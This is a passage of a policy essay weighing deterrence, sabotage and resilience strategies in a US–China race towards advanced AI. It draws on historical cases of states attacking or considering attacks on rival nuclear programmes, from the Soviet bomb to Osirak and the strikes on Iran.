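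Some measures work against each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would leave AI projects open to sabotage to reassure rivals, but A cannot do this while fully protecting them. Mueller adds that it would be difficult to leave the American AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure anyone, because it is very large, has many duplicate parts and belongs to several private companies. Sharing technology may make B less hostile but better able to attack, and the weapons that make A's threats believable may frighten B. Mueller is most enthusiastic about measures with few such drawbacks. Backup facilities give A little extra ability to attack, and the ability to identify an attacker seems useful in every case.

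He is more cautious about reassurance. A country's reputation changes slowly, and rivals pay more attention to its actions than to its words. Rewards tend to work best if they continue for as long as the rival behaves well, because both sides then have something to lose. For example, American and Chinese companies could develop some AI systems together. Even a project limited to the United States and its allies might reassure Beijing a little, if Beijing expected the allies to restrain the United States.

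### The case for riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) give the most weight to resilience. They think an all-out race is dangerous for the United States, particularly if states expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy is to make the American AI industry better able to survive attacks and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons as these change, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They want to avoid disaster however AI develops and to leave later leaders as many options as possible.

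Resilience would make mistakes about timing less dangerous. If B could defend itself against whatever A's new system produced, it would not need to know exactly when A was about to finish, and could wait for better evidence after an alarm. Resilience on A's side would also give B less reason to attack, because the damage would gain B less time. And if A lost only a tenth of its chips, it could spend weeks finding out who was responsible before deciding how to respond.

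Mazarr, who also favours resilience, objects that MAIM relies on a constant threat to strike first, whereas he credits second-strike forces with keeping the Cold War peaceful. The comparison supports resilience most clearly if both sides have it. If only A protects its data centres, B loses a way of stopping A and gets nothing in return. B would need its own defences against A's future weapons, and the United States is unlikely to help China build them.

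Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a secretive race between heavily protected projects would cause panic and uncontrolled escalation. They also argue that many objections to MAIM, such as the danger of attacking on poor intelligence, are really objections to racing to superintelligence. They are partly right, because B might misjudge A's progress under any policy. But MAIM encourages B to act on its judgement, whereas Rideout tries to make waiting safer.

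Private companies own most of the American AI industry, and Mueller expects them to resist measures that make them less efficient unless they are convinced of the need. He recommends having experts look for weak points as an attacker would, because the most serious ones may not be the most obvious. Backup sites and stronger defences take years to build, so companies would have to start paying for them while an attack still seemed unlikely.

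## What states did when a rival neared a decisive weapon

Several times since 1941, governments have had to decide whether to attack a rival before it gained a weapon or a level of strength they feared. Most of these cases involved nuclear weapons. None involved AI, but the leaders faced real consequences, unlike players in war games.

### The United States and the Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1954

In 1945 the United States was the only state with nuclear weapons, but its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them too and feared a surprise atomic attack on American cities. According to Gentile, who studied American planning for preventive war between 1945 and 1950, the idea of a first strike on such an enemy became widespread. Leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against an American ideal. Some of the strikes they discussed were preemptive, since leaders assumed that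 a Soviet attack was coming soon.

Historians disagree about how close preventive war came to being American policy. Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse towards it was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars had thought, according to a set of reviews published by H-Diplo/ISSF. But according to an article on the history site Bunk, the leading figures in American foreign policy considered preventive war un-American. Both views can be partly right. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. In 1953 President Eisenhower privately wondered whether his duty to future generations might require him to start a war at the best moment. By the end of 1954 his administration had formally rejected the idea.

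The United States had military as well as moral reasons for restraint. It was well ahead in atomic bombs, the decisive weapon of the time, but could not count on a quick victory. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. A year later the United States had nearly 300 bombs, and Soviet bombers could reach it only on one-way missions, but the Soviet army could still have invaded Western Europe.

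VPM's *Book Excerpt* (2006), from *Ethical Realism*, quotes Truman on preventive war: "You don't prevent anything but peace." The book argues that history has completely vindicated his side, because the Soviet Union was weaker than it seemed and eventually collapsed without a nuclear war. The argument is strong but depends on hindsight. The Cuban missile crisis could have ended much worse, and restraint in 1950 would then look less wise.

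The Soviet response is at least as relevant to AI, because the Soviet Union was the trailing state. Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, which was helped by spies inside the American project and tested a bomb four years later. He did not attack American nuclear facilities. This resembles the fast-follower strategy, but Stalin had few alternatives, because the Americans had already finished their bomb and he had no good way to hit a laboratory in New Mexico. His restraint is therefore weak evidence of what a state would do if it could reach the leader's project before it was finished.

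### The American study of a strike on China, 1963 to 1964

China decided to build a bomb in January 1955, during a crisis with the United States over islands near Taiwan. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) gives the most detailed account of the American reaction, using declassified documents. Although the United States was far ahead of China in every kind of military power, President Kennedy thought that a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s, and told advisers that China would be America's main antagonist by the end of the decade. He mused about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy China's facilities, adding that "they've only got a couple".

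In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to pressure China, including sabotage, a blockade, conventional air strikes, a South Korean invasion of North Korea and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. Their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, thought it unrealistic to use open force just to make China sign a nuclear test ban treaty, since China might not honor it. He also warned of retaliation and thought Soviet cooperation could decide whether China escalated or gave in.

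Kennedy therefore tried to recruit the Soviet Union, which had quarrelled with China and stopped helping its nuclear programme. In July 1963 his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, asked whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China or accept American action. Khrushchev would not discuss it. He thought a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained".

Taiwan was more willing. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, visited Washington that September and proposed that the United States fly Taiwanese commandos to the nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men could get that far without Chinese forces shooting them down. He wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The raid could have served either government's aims, though these differed. Kennedy mainly wanted to stop the programme, but he was also interested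 in weakening the Chinese government. Chiang's family hoped to retake mainland China, and a nuclear-armed China would probably have ended that hope.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did the most to weaken the case for an attack. In 1963 he argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia. He thought China would probably remain cautious because it would be exposed to American attack and unable to hit the United States. According to the National Security Archive, which has published many of the documents, officials in Washington understood that China wanted the bomb at least for basic security.

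In April 1964 Johnson completed a second study, on the attack itself. He found several problems:

- American intelligence might not have found all the important sites.
- Destroying the known ones would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defences.
- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia.
- Other countries would condemn an unprovoked attack, and some would call it racist.

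His first worry was well founded. American analysts expected China to use plutonium, as every earlier nuclear power had for its first bomb. They watched a suspected reactor at Baotou, and Taiwan's air force tried to fly a spy plane over it to see whether it was running. China's first bomb used enriched uranium instead, so an attack that concentrated on plutonium might not have stopped it. Kennedy's phrase about "a couple" of facilities was also optimistic, because the Joint Chiefs' plan for a conventional attack needed so many sorties that they suggested considering a nuclear attack.

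Some officials thought Johnson was too calm. George Rathjens, of the government's arms control agency, replied that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than the same loss would hurt China. He also thought Johnson gave too little weight to the chance that an attack would discourage other countries from building the bomb.

President Lyndon Johnson, who faced an election in November 1964, did not want a confrontation. He agreed to approach Moscow again, but this failed, and China tested its bomb on 16 October. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it did not attack its neighbours in the way Kennedy had feared. Burr and Richelson conclude that an American attack would have done far more harm than good.

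McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to both presidents, later said that this had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent", but the documents show a good deal of planning. It began before anyone had carefully studied what a Chinese bomb would change, and interest in an attack weakened after Robert Johnson studied the question. With a rival's AI, careful study could instead make an attack more likely if a government's analysts concluded that the system would change the balance of power.

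### Soviet threats to China, 1969

By 1969 the roles had reversed. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border that year, and the Soviet Union became much more worried about China's nuclear weapons than the United States was. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites. Burr and Richelson write that Moscow threatened to attack the sites, but they leave open whether it meant to do so.

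The Soviet Union was far stronger than China, but China had exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and might have been able to hit a few Soviet cities. The Soviet Union did not attack. In September 1969 the Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing's airport, and border talks began the next month.

The threat, even if it was a bluff, may have helped bring a reluctant China into talks about the border. But China kept its bombs and continued its weapons programme, and it prepared for war by digging shelters and moving people and industry inland. Supporters of MAIM need threats of sabotage to stop a rival's programme, which is harder than getting a rival to negotiate.

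### Japan's attack on a stronger country

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 is the clearest case here of a state attacking a stronger rival because waiting would weaken its own position, although the target was not a weapons programme. The American economy was several times larger than Japan's. Congress had approved a huge expansion of the navy in 1940, so Japan's position in the Pacific was about to get much worse, and the American oil embargo limited how long Japan could wait.

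Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to disable the Pacific Fleet for long enough to seize oil and other resources in Southeast Asia, and hoped that the Americans would then accept a settlement. It did not intend to destroy or rule the United States. The attack did less lasting damage than it first appeared to, because six of the eight battleships at Pearl Harbor returned to service and the aircraft carriers were elsewhere.

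The political effect was much greater. An essay on History News Network argues that the attack made Americans determined to fight a long war, the reaction Japanese planners had hoped to avoid. Japan said it acted for its own security, but Americans decided they had to destroy Japanese militarism. The essay concludes that a preventive attack makes a state look aggressive even when it is not.

This is a serious problem for a rival that wants to destroy only an AI project, because a limited aim keeps a war limited only if the victim believes in it. The comparison with Pearl Harbor is loose, because Japan killed more than 2,400 Americans and attacked several other territories at about the same time. Covert damage to a data centre would cause much less anger, though missile strikes on American soil might cause a similar amount.

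### Israel and Osirak

Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, in June 1981. Israel was stronger than Iraq and almost certainly had nuclear weapons already, though it has never admitted having them. Its prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Iraq would have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust. Fuhrmann adds in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, which made its programme look more threatening. The raid destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, but Iraq did not start a war over it.

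Scholars still argue about whether the raid slowed Iraq's programme. Those who think it did point out that Iraq lost the centrepiece of its nuclear work and that France did not replace it. Critics answer that the reactor was a poor way to make a bomb. France had supplied it for peaceful purposes, and international inspectors monitored it, which should have made it hard to produce plutonium in secret. After the raid, Saddam Hussein put far more money and people into a hidden effort to enrich uranium.

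The raid may therefore have closed one route to the bomb and made Iraq more determined to find another. During the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft missed some nuclear facilities because the United States did not know where they were, or that they existed. Inspectors then uncovered a large enrichment programme that might have produced a bomb within a few years. Iraq never finished it, mainly because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. Iraq's failure to acquire nuclear weapons therefore cannot be credited to the 1981 raid alone, since it also depended on a later war that Israel could not have predicted.

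An attack on an AI project could likewise destroy the computers but also persuade a divided government to pay for a larger, better-hidden project.

### Iran, from sabotage to open strikes

The long campaign against Iran's nuclear programme is the closest real example of the escalation ladder that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. The attackers were again the stronger side. Israel feared that Iran would use a bomb against it, or rely on one to deter retaliation while supporting Israel's enemies. For most of the campaign, Israel attacked the programme rather than the state.

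Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* describes covert force as a third option that states use when diplomacy is failing and war seems unwise. Israel has allegedly used it against Iran since 2007. Gunmen and bombers killed several nuclear scientists, including, in 2020, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of Iran's past weapons work. Explosions damaged the enrichment site at Natanz, and drones hit a company that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Most experts attribute the Stuxnet worm, which came to light in 2010, to the United States and Israel. It made centrifuges at Natanz spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings.

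Iran replaced the broken machines and went on enriching. The most effective limit on its programme was probably the 2015 nuclear deal, under which it gave up most of its enriched uranium and accepted close inspection. Horschig notes that Iran expanded its nuclear work again after the United States left the deal and restored sanctions in 2018. Sabotage may have helped bring about the deal by gaining time, but it did not stop the programme by itself.

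For more than a decade the campaign also stayed short of open war, which supports the view that a victim may tolerate covert attacks. But in June 2025 Israel bombed nuclear and military sites across Iran and killed scientists and commanders. Nine days later the United States dropped very large bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and hit a third site at Isfahan with missiles. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire ended the fighting.

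An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, but the Pentagon later suggested up to two years. International inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The attackers could measure damage to buildings from the air much more easily than they could find uranium that fits in a few vehicles.

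By March 2026 Iran and the United States were fighting again, and the new damage makes it harder to tell how much of any delay came from the 2025 strikes. At most, those strikes gained time, but they also reduced knowledge of what Iran had left.

### What predicts an attack

Individual cases can mislead, because people remember the dramatic ones. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every instance they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They then used statistical analysis to see which conditions made this more likely. They found three:

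1. The two states had fought each other before.
2. The state with the programme was highly autocratic.
3. The two states had very different interests in foreign policy.

The first result fits Osirak well. In 1977 Israel proposed to Iran that they jointly attack Iraq's nuclear sites, but Iran was not interested. Iran bombed Osirak on its own in September 1980, days after Iraq had invaded. Israel never attacked Algeria's nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had not fought a major war.

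FORRT, a project that records attempts to repeat published research, lists a successful rerun of this part of the analysis. Other researchers used the original data and code and got the same estimate for past violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. An estimate this large relative to its standard error would rarely appear by chance. The rerun confirms the calculation, but not the choice of cases or statistical model. Sobek, Foster and Robison also found a link across many countries between nuclear weapons programmes and the start of armed disputes. Their explanation is that rivals want to settle matters before the balance of power changes.

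Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941, and his chapter describes about as many cases in which a state considered attacking but held back. With so few cases, classifying a few differently could change the results.

The most surprising finding is that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seems to deter states. The individual cases partly contradict this. Fuhrmann himself writes that the United States refrained from attacking China and North Korea partly because of the military costs. In the 1980s, Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute, partly for fear of condemnation. George W. Bush declined to bomb a Syrian reactor in 2007 because he expected "severe blowback", and Israel bombed it instead.

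One possible explanation is that the dataset includes attacks that states only considered. A government that plans a strike and then cancels it out of fear has been deterred, but it still appears in the data as having considered an attack. The expected consequences of an attack may do little to stop governments from planning one but much more to stop them from carrying it out.

The three conditions give a mixed forecast for AI. China and the United States have not fought each other since the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, but their interests differ widely. If the United States is the leader, however, the target is a democracy. Fuhrmann notes that every attack on a state without nuclear weapons had a non-democratic target, although several democracies built or considered building the bomb. This pattern would make an American attack on a Chinese project more likely than the reverse. But those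 democracies were mostly allies or friends of the states best able to attack them, and Beijing may fear an American lead just as much even though the United States is a democracy.

### Who attacked whom

Attackers were usually the stronger side, especially when the two states were not already fighting. The table leaves out some smaller raids:

| Attack | Attacker had nuclear weapons | Target state had them | Already fighting | Immediate result |
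|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and the United States on a heavy-water plant in Norway, 1942–44 | No | No | Yes | First raid failed; later ones caused delays |
| Iran on Osirak, 1980 | No | No | Yes | Minor damage |
| Israel on Osirak, 1981 | Yes | No | No | Reactor destroyed |
| Iraq on Iran's Bushehr power plant, from 1984 | No | No | Yes | Damage to an unfinished plant |
| United States on Iraqi sites, 1991 | Yes | No | Yes | Heavy damage, but some sites escaped |
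| Iraq on Israel's Dimona site, 1991 | No | Yes | Yes | Missiles missed |
| Israel on a Syrian reactor, 2007 | Yes | No | No | Reactor heavily damaged |
| Stuxnet and other sabotage in Iran, from about 2007 | Yes | No | No | Temporary setbacks |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, 2025 | Yes | No | No | Delay of uncertain length |

In every case that began in peacetime, a nuclear-armed state attacked one without nuclear weapons. This fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that a leading state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly than a trailing state is to prevent one. The finding fits less well when the target is a great power. The United States considered attacking the Soviet Union and China, and the Soviet Union considered attacking China, but neither did.

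Iraq's missile attack on Dimona is the only case in the table of a state without nuclear weapons attacking the nuclear site of a state that had them. Iraq was already losing a war, and the missiles came nowhere near the target. Egypt planned to destroy Dimona during the crisis of 1967, when Israel was close to having a bomb, but did not attack. Libya looked for partners to attack Dimona after the Osirak raid but found none.

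Weaker states sometimes fight nuclear-armed ones. Avey's *Tempting Fate* studies such confrontations, including China's and Iraq's with the United States and Egypt's with Israel. One of his lists contains 16 wars. But the weaker states mostly fought over territory or influence, and did not set out to destroy the stronger side's weapons programme.

No nuclear-armed state in this record attacked another nuclear-armed state's programme in peacetime, whether it was ahead or behind. A missile or bomb attack by China on American AI projects, or by the United States on Chinese ones, would be the first of its kind. The evidence on covert sabotage between nuclear powers is weaker, because a successful operation might never become public.

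### A weapons site and an AI industry

The easiest targets were programmes that depended on one site. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main facility, and Israel could set back the whole effort by destroying it. Fuhrmann, writing well before the 2025 strikes, listed six places in Iran that an attacker would probably have to hit, and thought an attack on Iran was much less likely to succeed. If critics of MAIM are right that an attacker would face hundreds of AI targets, a leading AI industry resembles Iran's programme more than Iraq's, and is far larger than either.

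Destroying even a single site can take several attempts. Norway's heavy-water plant was the main weak point of Germany's nuclear effort. A British commando raid on it failed in 1942. A year later, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs and delayed production by a few months. Saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water in 1944. Germany could not easily get heavy water elsewhere, whereas an AI company can store copies of its model in several countries.

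The chip industry may be the closest thing in AI to that plant. Destroying Taiwan's chip factories could slow American AI development more than bombing several data centres in the United States. American companies could still use the chips they already had, so an attacker would have to act years before the system it feared was ready. Destroying the factories would also harm China and much of the world economy, but a state already at war over Taiwan might accept that harm or cause it unintentionally.

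Civilian status has not reliably protected facilities from attack. Osirak and Bushehr were both officially civilian, and both were bombed. A 1977 treaty gives nuclear power plants special protection in war. Data centres have no such special protection, though the general ban on attacking civilian objects covers them unless they are being used for military purposes. Attacking commercial AI would affect many more people than attacking a half-built reactor did. Companies, banks and hospitals would lose services they use every day, and their government would be under greater pressure to respond.

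It is also easier to tell when a nuclear programme has succeeded. American intelligence misjudged how China would make its bomb but still knew by the late summer of 1964 that a test was near, and the explosion itself was unmistakable. An AI project may have no comparable event. The Osirak and Syrian raids suggest that strikes work best early, but a rival that attacked an AI project early would have the least evidence to justify it.

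The last difference is what a state loses by doing nothing. Robert Johnson could advise the United States to live with a Chinese bomb because American forces would remain far stronger. A state that trails in AI cannot assume that its forces will remain stronger than its rival's. Its position would be closer to that of the Soviet Union in 1945, except that it might already have nuclear weapons. If its leaders trust those weapons to keep working, they have a reason to be patient that Stalin lacked.
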